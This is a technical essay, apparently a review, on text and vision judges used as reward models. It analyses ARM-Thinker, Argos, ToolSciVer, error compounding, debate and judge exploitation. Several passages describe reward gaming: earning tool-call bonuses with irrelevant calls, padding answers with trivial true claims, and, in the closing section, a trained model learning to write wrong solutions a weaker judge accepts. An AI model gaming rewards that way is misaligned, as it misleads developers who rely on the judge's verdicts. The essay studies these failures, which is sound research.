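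In one example, one answer gives 89104 as the zip code for mailing a consumer complaint form, and the other gives 89706. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model Ding and colleagues built ARM-Thinker from, chose 89104 and described a "Mail to" section with a Las Vegas address. ARM-Thinker searched the document for the zip code, received five pages, and found the correct code, 89706, in a Carson City mailing address.

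### Rewards for calling tools

Ding and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 46,000 examples. Roughly 40,000 were ordinary comparisons of answers about images, and the rest came from tasks that call for tools. Stronger vision-language models wrote the example judgments. Ding and colleagues discarded questions that the original model got right in all five attempts, then kept only the judgments with the right format, the right verdict and successful tool calls.

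They then trained the model with a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model judged the same item several times, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely.

The rewards changed partway through. In the first stage, an attempt earned one reward for correct formatting and another for calling at least one tool, whether or not its verdict was right. In the second stage, the verdict counted:

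| Final verdict | Tool calls | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | At least one | Format + attempted call |
| Right | None successful | Format + correct verdict |
| Right | At least one successful | Format + correct verdict + successful call |

The last bonus depends only on whether a tool call succeeded, although Ding and colleagues describe it as credit for tool use that contributes directly to a correct verdict. A judge could earn it by enlarging an irrelevant corner of the image and then basing its verdict on the whole image.

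ARM-Thinker compares this scheme with two simpler ones. When rewarded only for accuracy and format, the model made about 0.7 tool calls per item and reached 77.5% accuracy. A fixed bonus for calling a tool raised this to about 1.15 calls per item, but accuracy rose only to 78.5%. The model trained with ARM-Thinker's scheme had the highest accuracy with about 1.12 calls per item, so the number of calls evidently mattered less than which attempts earned the bonus.

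The paper also states that tool use emerged from rewards without demonstrations, which is hard to accept because the fine-tuning stage included demonstrations.

### How much the tools contributed

Ding and colleagues built ARMBench-VL to test judges that use tools. It has 550 items about small details in images, 460 about long documents and 489 about whether an answer follows instructions such as a word limit. For the first two groups, a large vision-language model wrote wrong answers to match the correct ones in style and length, so a judge should gain little by choosing the longer answer.

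| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ARM-Thinker | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 50.1% | 67.8% | 65.8% |
| RewardBench 2 (text only) | 47.1% | 59.6% | 65.5% |
| ARMBench-VL: small details | 51.8% | 67.6% | 61.8% |
| ARMBench-VL: following instructions | 45.4% | 73.8% | 69.5% |
| ARMBench-VL: long documents | 41.1% | 52.4% | 58.7% |

ARM-Thinker improved on its original model on all three benchmarks, by 16.2 points on average. The paper claims that it also surpasses GPT-4o, but their averages are 64.0% and 64.9%. UnifiedReward-7B, a reward model of the same size that calls no tools, scored 66.1% on VL-RewardBench, only 1.7 points less than ARM-Thinker.

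The largest gain on ARMBench-VL was 28.4 points on following instructions, where the tools check only the answer's text. This contradicts the paper's claim that the largest gains came on long documents and small details. On documents, ARM-Thinker did barely better than guessing, assuming the single-answer items call for a yes/no verdict, which a guess would get right about 50% of the time. The zip code example therefore makes document search look more effective than it was.

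Ding and colleagues also ran both models with and without tools, which helps separate the effect of the tools from the effect of training. V* and HR-Bench test how well a model answers questions about small details in large images, not how well it judges answers.

| Model | ARMBench-VL | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.1% | 75.4% | 69.1% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with tools | 44.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
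| ARM-Thinker without tools | 59.2% | 82.2% | 76.6% | 70.5% |
| ARM-Thinker with tools | 64.6% | 86.4% | 80.1% | 73.7% |

Tools made the model worse before training, by as much as 25 points on V*, but helped on every test after training. Most of the total gain still came from the training itself. On ARMBench-VL, training added 13.1 of the 18.5 points gained and the tools added 5.4, or about 29%. On the other three tests, the tools' share was between 32% and 38%.

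Even 5.4 points may overstate the gain from tools. ARM-Thinker learned to judge with tools, so switching them off could make it worse than a model trained on the same data without them. The figure also combines the gains from looking at the image and from checking the answer's text. A text-only judge could gain more or less from visual tools, because it starts without an image.

### Argos: choosing how to score each answer

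*Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (Tan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier called Argos. A language model acts as a planner and chooses scoring functions for each answer, and a formula combines their results into a reward. Argos doesn't call tools to reach a verdict of its own. Most of the team works at Microsoft Research.

Argos scores a vision-language model that is learning to reason about images and videos. That model writes coordinates next to the objects it mentions, which gives Argos something to check. The planner can choose from six functions:

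| Function | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Visual grounding | Whether the coordinates fall on the named objects in a photograph or video |
| Visual grounding for synthetic images | The same for charts, documents and diagrams |
| Exact match | Whether the answer is identical to the reference |
| Numeric tolerance | Whether a number is within 5% of the reference |
| Semantic match | Whether the answer means the same as the reference |
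| Reasoning quality | How well the reasoning supports the answer |

Under its instructions, the planner normally picks one of the two grounding functions and one of the three functions that compare the answer with the reference, and it can also add reasoning quality. That allows only 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 plans.

It is unclear whether the planner sees the image. Tan and colleagues describe Argos as a multimodal agent that receives the image, but the published prompt gives the planner only a list of file paths. Seeing the image may not matter much for this job, since the question usually reveals whether it concerns a photograph or a chart. The planner also receives the correct answer, so Argos has the easier task of judging answers against a reference.

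To check a point, an object detector looks for the named object and a segmentation model outlines it. The point scores 1 if it falls inside the outline and 0 otherwise, and the grounding score is the average over all points. For charts and other synthetic images, where the detector may fail, a model trained to point at things replaces the detector. For videos, a larger vision-language model also checks whether each described event appears in the cited frames.

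The reward is

R = A if A < τ, and otherwise R = (A + G + 0.1Q) / 2.1,

where A is the score for the answer, G for grounding and Q for reasoning. The threshold τ is 1, so a wrong answer earns nothing for good grounding.

Suppose the question is how many people are waiting at the crossing in the street photograph, and the reference answer is 2. The model answers 2, but in its reasoning it marks three points as people, one of which is on a bollard, so G is 2/3. If Q is 0.8, the reward is (1 + 0.67 + 0.08) / 2.1 = 0.83. The reward would be 0.51 if all three points were in the wrong place, and 0 if the answer were wrong.

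The grounding score measures whether the model locates an object correctly, not whether its description of the object is accurate. If the model points accurately at the woman walking away but describes her as waiting, the point still scores 1. Woodpecker's detector has the same weakness with actions and relations.

The numeric check also allows errors above 5% for small numbers. It divides the error by the correct value or by 1, whichever is larger, so it accepts 0.24 when the correct value is 0.20.

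### What Argos did for the model it trained

Tan and colleagues used Argos first to select examples for fine-tuning and then to provide rewards. Only about 3.1% of the candidate examples were usable. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 85,000 examples and used about 4,500 more for reinforcement learning.

The trained model improved most on CounterCurate, which tests relations such as left and right, rising from 61.4% to 85.3%. On EB-Alfred, a set of simulated household tasks, it rose from 1.9% to 14.7%. On BLINK, a set of visual perception problems, it rose only from 54.4% to 56.0%, although the paper's text reports a gain of over 12%. These comparisons combine the effects of fine-tuning and the rewards.

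In a smaller experiment, Tan and colleagues started three runs from the same fine-tuned model, with about 1,500 training examples, and changed only what earned a reward.

| Benchmark | Answer only | Answer and grounding | Answer, grounding and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 55.8% | 56.9% | 57.6% |
| MindCube | 36.3% | 36.3% | 37.2% |
| CV-Bench | 77.5% | 76.9% | 79.5% |
| CounterCurate | 82.5% | 81.9% | 81.9% |
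| HallusionBench | 48.0% | 48.7% | 49.1% |
| SugarCrepe | 86.7% | 87.5% | 88.0% |
| EB-Alfred | 13.1% | 14.0% | 14.3% |
| EB-Habitat | 18.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The full reward beat the answer-only reward by 1.0 point on average. Grounding contributed only 0.2 points of this, despite having ten times the weight of reasoning. EB-Alfred has about 300 tasks, so its 1.2-point gain represents three or four more completed tasks. The rewards may help, but these gains are too small to show that visual checks had much effect on the final answers.

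They may still have improved the reasoning. In another small run, the model's coordinates quickly became less accurate when only the answer earned a reward, and accuracy on a separate set of questions also fell.

Neither experiment tests the planner, because both compare Argos with simpler rewards, not with a verifier that runs a fixed set of functions every time. They also measure the trained model's performance, so they don't show how often Argos's own scores were right.

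### ToolSciVer: checking claims against scientific figures

In *ToolSciVer*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to decide whether the tables and figures in a scientific paper support a claim. This task is close to judging an answer one claim at a time. The model receives the images along with captions and other text, and can make up to five tool calls.

It has tools for three kinds of image. For a table, it can request a single row or column as text. For a chart, it can have a stronger vision-language model return the labels and values as structured text. For other figures, it can enlarge a region. A text-only judge could also use the table and chart tools if it were told which images were available.

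The table gives accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B on two benchmarks. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues used the same claims to train models with OpenThinkIMG's method and with VTool-R1, another method for teaching models to use visual tools.

| Version | SciVer | MuSciClaims |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 70.10% | 60.99% |
| ToolSciVer's tools, no training | 70.10% | 71.88% |
| OpenThinkIMG | 75.80% | 76.04% |
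| VTool-R1 | 81.20% | 76.83% |
| ToolSciVer | 81.20% | 78.61% |

As with ARM-Thinker, offering tools without training was unreliable. It lowered accuracy on SciVer for four of the five models that Zhou and colleagues tested and left the fifth unchanged, while training helped all five.

The gains are harder to attribute to the specialised tools. VTool-R1 matched ToolSciVer on SciVer, and with the larger Qwen3.5-9B, OpenThinkIMG scored 84.40% to ToolSciVer's 80.00%. Some of the gain on charts may also come from the stronger vision model that reads them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no tools and no training on these claims, scored 79.41% on MuSciClaims, slightly above every version of ToolSciVer.

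### The same verifier without the image

One of Zhou and colleagues' experiments does test a text-only judge. With help from GPT-5.5, they wrote down the visual evidence needed to check each of 300 claims. They then gave the verifier each claim with its caption, context and written evidence, but no image or tools.

| Type of evidence | Qwen3.5-4B | After ToolSciVer training |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 60% | 71% |
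| Charts | 75% | 84% |
| Figures with several panels | 46% | 60% |
| Overall | 60.33% | 71.67% |

Training with tools made the model 11.3 points better at using evidence it was given. That is about the same as its total gain on SciVer, so much of ToolSciVer's improvement probably comes from better reasoning. The model's ability to find evidence also improved, but less. The required evidence appeared in its reasoning or tool results for 90% of the claims, compared with 83% for the original model without tools. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Zhou and colleagues could check only what the original model wrote.

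Even when given the evidence in writing, the trained model was wrong about 28% of the time. Some of that evidence may have been incomplete, and a larger language model would probably do better. But a small text judge can still fail when the perception model has supplied the evidence it needs.

The trained model's tool calls also failed most often on figures with several panels. They ran successfully 51% of the time on these figures, compared with 97% on both tables and charts.

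### Paying for calls that aren't needed

Every call takes time and adds text to the judge's input. ARM-Thinker rewards a correct verdict more with a successful call than without one, which encourages at least one call on every item. Zhou and colleagues instead reduce the reward when the judge makes more calls than the claim seems to need.

Their method looks at a group of attempts on the same claim and finds the correct attempt with the fewest calls. If that number is n and another attempt makes m calls, its reward is multiplied by

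- cos(mπ / (2m + 5)) if n = 0,
- sin(mπ / (m + n)) if n is at least 1.

When one attempt succeeds without tools, a correct attempt keeps 90% of its main reward if it makes one call, 77% if it makes two, and 50% if it makes five. When the shortest correct attempt needs one call, a correct attempt keeps the full reward with one call and 87% with two. The rule therefore allows more calls on claims where the model needs them.

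Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with and without this rule, then tested both versions with a prompt that encouraged tool use.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per claim | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Average response length in tokens | 2,760 | 1,362 |
| Accuracy on SciVer | 76.96% | 81.20% |
| Accuracy on MuSciClaims | 73.47% | 78.61% |

The rule cut calls by 30% and halved response length, while accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points. The unnecessary calls had apparently been lowering accuracy as well as using extra compute.

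A text judge would need a modified version of this rule, because it can't read the figure without a tool. When the text it already has doesn't settle a yes/no claim, a guess will still be right half the time. If four attempts in a group guess, at least one will be right about 94% of the time. A correct guess sets n to 0, and the rule then penalises the attempts that checked the image.

For a claim that takes five calls to check with 90% accuracy, the average main reward would be 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Training would favour guessing on the claims that are hardest to check. One remedy would be to base n on the number of calls needed to be right reliably, instead of on a single correct attempt.

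## How errors build up across calls

A text judge that checks an answer claim by claim combines several replies from a perception model into one verdict. A small error rate on each reply can become a large error rate on the verdict, and repeating the calls reduces only some kinds of error. The calculations in this section are about judging, but most of the measurements come from models that answer questions about images.

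### Five claims checked one at a time

Suppose an answer contains five atomic claims. The perception model checks each one correctly 90% of the time, its errors are independent, and the judge accepts the answer only if all five claims pass. The judge then accepts a fully correct answer with probability

0.9⁵ = 0.59.

If one claim is false, the judge accepts the answer only when the perception model wrongly confirms that claim and correctly confirms the other four:

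0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.066.

So the judge wrongly rejects 41% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 6.6% of answers with one false claim.

| Accuracy of each check | Accepts a correct one-claim answer | Accepts a correct five-claim answer | Accepts a five-claim answer with one false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 59.0% | 6.6% |
| 95% | 95% | 77.4% | 4.1% |
| 99% | 99% | 95.1% | 1.0% |

This rule penalises detail. A correct answer with one claim passes 90% of the time, but a correct answer with five claims passes 59% of the time. For the longer answer to pass 90% of the time, each check would need to be right 97.9% of the time.

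The judge's acceptances are more reliable than its rejections. If half of the five-claim answers are correct and the other half each contain one false claim, 10% of the accepted answers are flawed, but 30% of the rejected ones are correct.

These results depend on the perception model being equally reliable on true and false claims. Many models are biased towards answering "yes", as PaLI was in DSG's tests. If a model confirms 98% of true claims and 30% of false ones, the judge accepts 90% of correct five-claim answers and 28% of those with one false claim, so wrong acceptances become a bigger problem than wrong rejections.

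### Averaging and weighing the replies

The judge can avoid penalising long answers by scoring each answer on the share of its claims that pass. If each check is right 90% of the time, a correct answer averages 0.90 however long it is. A five-claim answer with one false claim averages (4 × 0.9 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.74. With one false claim in 20, the average is 0.86, so the mistake barely lowers the score, even if it is the one detail the user cares about.

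Accepting any answer that passes at least four of five checks is no better, because the judge would accept 92% of correct answers but also 69% of answers with one false claim.

A better approach is to work out what the replies imply. Suppose four claims pass and one fails, and an answer is either fully correct or has one false claim, which could be any of the five. The probability of this exact pattern of replies is

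- 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.066 if the answer is correct,
- (0.9 × 0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9³) / 5 = 0.124 if it has one false claim.

The pattern is therefore about 1.9 times as likely when the answer is flawed as when it is correct. If half of all answers are correct, an answer with this pattern has a 35% chance of being correct. If 80% are correct, the chance is 68%, and the strict rule rejects an answer that is probably right. A single failed check is a reason to look at that claim again.

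When the judge compares two answers, it can avoid much of the problem by asking only about the point where they differ. Suppose two five-claim answers differ in one claim, which is true in one answer and false in the other, and each check is 90% accurate. If the judge checks all ten claims separately and picks the answer with more passes, tossing a coin for ties, it chooses correctly 79% of the time. If it asks only about the disputed claim, it chooses correctly 90% of the time and makes one call instead of ten.

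### Asking the same question again

A random error varies between tries, so repetition can remove it. If each try is right 90% of the time and errors are random, the majority of three tries is right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

A systematic error recurs each time the question is asked. Suppose the perception model gets 10% of claims wrong and half of those errors are systematic, so it always gets 5% of claims wrong. On the other 95%, its error rate is 5.3%, and a majority vote over three tries lowers that to 0.8%. Overall accuracy rises only from 90% to 94.2%, and more tries cannot raise it above 95%.

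The next table applies this to answers with five claims. In each pair, the first figure is how often the judge accepts a correct answer, and the second is how often it accepts one with a false claim. In the last row, the judge repeats only failed checks and rejects a claim if it fails twice.

| Rule | All errors random | Half of errors systematic |
|---|---|---|
| One check per claim | 59.0% / 6.6% | 59.0% / 6.6% |
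| Majority of three checks | 86.8% / 2.5% | 74.3% / 4.5% |
| Second check of failed claims | 95.1% / 18.3% | 76.3% / 11.9% |

The majority vote takes 15 calls if the judge always makes all three calls for each claim. Rechecking only the claims that fail takes about 5.5 calls for a correct answer, but it lets more false claims through because each one gets two chances to pass.

Rewording a question may fix errors that repeating it can't. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, the model's internal encoding contains the evidence for the right answer. The conservative lower bounds are 77.5% and 61.0%. The information ceiling described earlier does not prevent a correct answer in these cases, so a different question could in principle bring out the missing fact.

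### Errors that several models share

Different models also make overlapping errors, which limits how much a vote among them can help. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 vision-language models from eight families on questions about images. Accuracy on individual questions had a correlation of 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. On VQAv2, the 17 models carried about as much information as three independent voters. A vote weighted by each model's accuracy scored 86.7%, only 0.4 points above the best single model.

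A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that n correlated ones are worth, where ρ is the correlation between them:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Given Bugaud's correlations, two models from the same family count as 1.20 independent votes, and two from different families count as 1.31. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) also found that models with the same architecture tend to make the same errors, but it reports low correlations between architectures on college-level questions. The benefit of mixing families may therefore depend on the task.

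Shared errors do the most damage when the perception model tends to make the same mistakes as the model it is checking. If an answering model makes 1,000 claims and 90% are right, 100 are false. A perception model that is also right 90% of the time wrongly confirms 10 of those false claims if the two models' errors are independent, but about 70 if their errors have a correlation of 0.67.

The perception model's overall accuracy is still 90% in the second case, because it now makes only about 30 mistakes on the 900 true claims, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem. But the judge now accepts 61% of five-claim answers with one false claim, up from 6.6%, and 84% of correct answers, up from 59%. The transcript would also look convincing, because the perception model independently makes the same mistake as the answer.

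This is only an illustration, because Bugaud measured open questions, on which two models can both be wrong in different ways. In a yes/no check of a false claim, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer, because the only wrong reply is to confirm the claim. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives six examples in which three independently trained models confidently gave the same wrong answer while largely ignoring the image. These examples were selected because all three models failed on them, so they show that such errors exist but not how common they are.

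A developer can reduce the risk of shared mistakes by choosing a perception model from a different family than the answering model, or by using a different kind of tool, such as a text reader or an object detector. These tools also make mistakes, but they are less likely to make the same ones as the answering model.

### A wrong reply that sets the next question

When the judge writes its questions in advance, a wrong reply affects one claim. In a question loop it can affect everything that follows. (A missed object has a similar effect under DSG's dependency rule.)

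In the earlier car-door example, the judge needs two correct replies to find the right car before it can ask about the door. Suppose that if either reply is wrong, the judge asks about the wrong car and is right half the time by luck. With 90% accuracy per reply, the judge is right 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.5 ≈ 82% of the time.

The loop of follow-up questions still scores higher than the 70% from a single description. With 80% accuracy per reply, the loop scores 69% and the single description 65%. Below about 71% accuracy per reply, the loop scores lower than the single description. Follow-up questions are therefore least useful when the perception model is weak, even though a weak model's first description leaves the most to ask about.

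Earlier turns in a conversation can also mislead the perception model. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models on 2,000 six-turn dialogues about photographs. The first question is about what is in the picture, and the second is about details. The third assumes something false, such as asking why an object that isn't there is running. The fourth refers back to the false detail with words like "it", and the fifth asks for a conclusion based on that detail. The sixth turn is an instruction to look closely at the image again.

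| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.35% | 31.60% | 1.70% | 0.60% | 0.50% | 33.10% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.95% | 33.30% | 56.95% | 26.70% | 9.35% | 69.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.25% | 34.95% | 50.95% | 24.25% | 10.60% | 74.40% |
| GPT-5 | 67.95% | 38.95% | 46.70% | 51.85% | 49.35% | 77.80% |
| Seed-1.6 | 65.60% | 37.80% | 69.25% | 63.95% | 62.55% | 78.25% |

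Qwen3-VL-32B rejected a false premise more than half the time when it first came up, but was right only 9% of the time two turns later. GPT-5 and Seed-1.6 held up much better.

Errors also clustered within dialogues. If GPT-5's errors in turns 3 to 5 were independent, it would get all three turns right in 12% of dialogues, but it did so in 23%. For Seed-1.6, the expected figure was 28% and the actual figure was 42%. Some of this clustering may arise because certain photographs are easier, but early mistakes that lead to later ones would also produce it.

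Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop in turn 2 to the growing dialogue history, though questions about details are also harder than questions about which objects are present. Performance recovered in turn 6, where most models did better than in turn 1, but the last question may be easier, or the request to look again may have been a hint that something was wrong. The false premises were deliberate traps, and an ordinary misreading might spread less.

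Jiang and colleagues' remedy adjusts the model's internal processing to give the image more weight. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy in turn 5 from 3.15% to 3.50%, which is too little to matter. A text judge has a simpler option because it controls what the perception model receives: it can ask each question in a new conversation that contains only the image and the question. The perception model then can't build on its earlier replies, although the judge can still carry a mistake into the wording of its next question.

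### When the question changes the reply

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested what vision-language models do when text contradicts an image. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a false description detailed enough to lead a reader to a specific wrong answer. Ten models then answered the questions, given the image, the description and a warning that the text might contain errors.

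On VQAv2, the false text lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 79.5% to 28.7% and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 85.5% to 50.8%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 70.8%, and Claude Sonnet's did not fall. Telling a model to focus on the image helped little. Qwen2-VL-7B's preference for text was 14.2% with that instruction and 16.8% when it was told to focus on the text. These models are now old, but many of the systems described earlier use perception models with about 7 billion parameters, about the size of the two that did badly here.

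The models also trusted text more when it was relevant to the question. A candidate answer is highly relevant and may be false, so showing the perception model the whole answer, as suggested earlier, tells it what to look for but could also mislead it. The judge can instead name the subject of a claim without repeating the claim. For example, it can ask "How many people are standing at the kerb?" rather than "Are three people waiting?", which supplies the number.

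A matching reply to an open question is stronger evidence than a "yes" to a yes/no question. Suppose a perception model, asked whether a claimed count is right, says "yes" to 95% of true counts and 40% of false ones. A "yes" then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 2.4. If the same model, asked for the count, gives the claimed number for 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a match multiplies the odds by 8. These rates are invented, but open questions have this advantage whenever a model is more likely to accept a wrong number than to produce it.

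In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images with existing questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each, one of them from the image alone. All 11 models they tested scored lowest on the questions written from the image alone. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0% on these, and Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8% to 10.0%.

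Singla and colleagues conclude that models rely on the wording of questions and on prior knowledge, but their own control makes this a doubtful explanation for the drop. Without the images, six open models scored only 5% to 9% on the original questions, so the wording was little help. The new questions were probably just harder. A language model rated them 4.07 out of 5 for difficulty, compared with 2.50 for the originals, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of their answers.

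The result still matters for a text judge because a perception model that is right 90% of the time on a benchmark may do much worse on the judge's questions. A developer should measure accuracy on those questions before using a figure like 90% in the five-claim calculation.

### Replies about images that aren't there

A perception model may reply confidently even when it has no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With the kinds of extra instructions evaluators often add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

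These invented details are systematic, so a vote would not remove them. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical images 200 times each, diagnoses of disease were more common overall than normal results and refusals. The models' accuracy also dropped markedly when the prompt said there was no image and asked for a guess, compared with prompts that implied an image was present.

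A text judge may therefore see a normal-looking transcript even when an upload failed or a crop was empty. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) uses the mutual information introduced earlier to explain why vision models answer anyway. Ordinary training rewards a model for using the image only to the extent that the image adds information about the answer beyond what the question reveals. Many training questions reveal a lot about the answer, and the training data rarely include a blank or mismatched image with "I can't tell" as the right answer.

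Researchers trained ten vision-language models on questions paired with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same type and a wrong image of another type. Before training, the models gave unsupported answers to between 45.0% and 88.2% of the questions with a blank or wrong image. After training, the range across 15 training runs was 2.9% to 18.1%. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same type, such as another patient's X-ray.

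(To measure this, Ahmed and colleagues used a text judge themselves. It read a caption of the image that each model had actually received, and they checked it against 420 human labels.)

The trained models also declined to answer some questions about valid images. For one model, the refusal rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, depending on the random seed used in training. If refusals are independent, a perception model that declines 3.5% of questions resolves every claim in a five-claim answer 84% of the time. With a 25% refusal rate, that falls to 24%. The judge therefore needs to treat a refusal as "undecided", because counting it as a failed check would again cause correct answers to be rejected.

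Applied to the street photograph, these findings suggest questions like the following.

| Risky question | What is wrong with it | Safer question |
|---|---|---|
| Are three people waiting at the crossing? | It supplies the number and invites a "yes" | How many people are standing at the kerb? |
| What colour is the cyclist's helmet? | It takes the helmet for granted | What, if anything, is on the cyclist's head? |
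| The cyclist is beside the far car. Is its door open? | It passes on an earlier reply that may be wrong | For each red car, is a door open, and is a cyclist next to it? |

The judge can also include a question whose answer it knows, such as the colour of a test patch in the corner of the image. A wrong reply would show that the image never arrived. None of these experiments tested such rewordings in a text judge, so how much they help is unknown.

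### A second vision model as a witness

If one perception model can be confidently wrong, the judge can consult another and see whether they disagree. Adhikari and Lapata (2025) tested this with a text-only judge in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, though the task was to answer questions about images, not to judge a separate model's answers.

The experiments used four vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each: LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and two versions of Molmo. Each pair of models debated the questions from MME, MMMU and MathVista on which their answers differed. Each model defended its own answer, whereas many earlier debate experiments assigned models a side.

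In the first round, each model lists what it observes in the image and uses those observations to argue for its answer. In the second, each model reads its opponent's arguments and responds to the points where they disagree. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter language model, receives the question, both answers, the debate and each model's description of the image. It scores every observation from 1 to 3 for relevance, plausibility and detail, and keeps only those with full marks. It then checks whether each model's remaining observations fit that model's own description, and chooses an answer. On multiple-choice questions, it can reject both answers.

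In consultancy, the comparison method, the judge questions a single vision model for two rounds while that model argues for its answer. This makes consultancy a question loop with a biased vision model. The table covers only questions on which the models disagreed.

| Vision model | Accuracy alone | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
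| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

Much of Molmo-O's gain of nearly 29 points comes from pairing a weak model with stronger ones. The fairest comparison is with Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest of the four models. Debate beat Qwen's own answers by 5.5 points but beat consultancy with Qwen by only 0.6. Debate made the results worse when one model was far better than the other, as with Qwen and Molmo-O on MME.

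MME's questions have yes/no answers, so when two models disagree, one must be right and a coin toss would score 50%. An accuracy of about 60% across all three benchmarks is better than guessing but far from reliable. The table has no row for the judge deciding from only the question and the two descriptions, so it is unclear how much the debate helps.

The judge learned to discount one-sided arguments somewhat. In consultancy, every model except Qwen convinced the judge much more often than it answered correctly, while in debate the models' success rates were roughly in line with their accuracy.

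Two published examples show how the consistency check can succeed or fail. In one, a model made claims about cars in an image that it had described as showing only clouds and sky, and the judge dismissed those claims. In the other, two versions of Molmo disagreed about which of two US states was shaded darker on a map, and each reversed its account of the colours between rounds. A judge can detect that both models are inconsistent, but it cannot see the map to check which account is right.

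Adhikari and Lapata's judge asks no questions during a debate. In the map example, a judge able to ask questions could have asked each model about one state's shade at a time, without mentioning the other state. Their judge only weighs the arguments it receives, so a fluent argument based on an invented detail could win. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge this risk and suggest giving the judge partial access to the image.

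The debate also starts only when two models disagree, so the judge can't catch a mistake they both make. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and the judge resolves 60% of disagreements correctly. If their errors are independent, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 91.8%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.53, it rises only to 90.8%. Comparing the models' answers is more useful for deciding which replies to trust. With independent errors, the models agree 82% of the time and are right in 98.8% of those cases. At a correlation of 0.53, they agree more often but are right in only 93.7% of those cases.

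*Seeing Before Agreeing* argues that agreement between vision models is reliable only if they also rely on the same regions of the image. In its system, each model points out the regions behind its answer, and the models then check one another's regions. The paper reports that this system has the best average score on six benchmarks. A text-only judge could also ask for the coordinates of these regions and compare them, although two models can look at the same region and misread it in the same way.

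### Does the judge need the argument?

Work on text suggests that hearing from a second model may matter more than having the two models rebut each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), two models argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. The judge's accuracy was close to the 77% it reached when the models could respond to each other. Either the models' rebuttals were poor or the judge didn't benefit from them. If the same is true for images, a text judge could skip the debate, question two perception models separately and follow up where their replies conflict.

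Debate may also help people more than it helps language models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people and language models judge debates about little-known scientific and technological topics. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the language models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that could be due to chance.

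These debates involved no images, and the debaters had no source that the judge lacked. Earlier research summarised by Carro and colleagues found that debate works better when the debaters can read a text the judge can't. A text-only judge is closer to that situation, so Carro and colleagues' own result is a reason for caution but not strong evidence against debates about images.

### Training a model against the judge

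The error rates so far assume that the judged model doesn't exploit the judge's errors. If developers use the judge's verdicts as rewards, training reinforces any wrong answers the judge accepts.

At the error rates used in the five-claim calculation, if every claim must pass, a correct one-claim answer earns an average reward of 0.90 and a correct five-claim answer earns 0.59, so training would favour short answers. If the reward is instead the share of claims that pass, a model can offset a mistake by adding obvious facts. An answer consisting of one false claim averages 0.10, but adding nine trivial true claims raises the average to 0.82.

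Shared and systematic errors are harder to correct for than random ones. Repeated checks catch claims that the perception model gets wrong at random, but a false claim that it always confirms still earns full reward.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show how this kind of exploitation develops in mathematics, where they could check the true answers. They trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash against a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the average vote, which should smooth out random errors. The reward kept rising even after accuracy peaked early at 72.6% and began to fall, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

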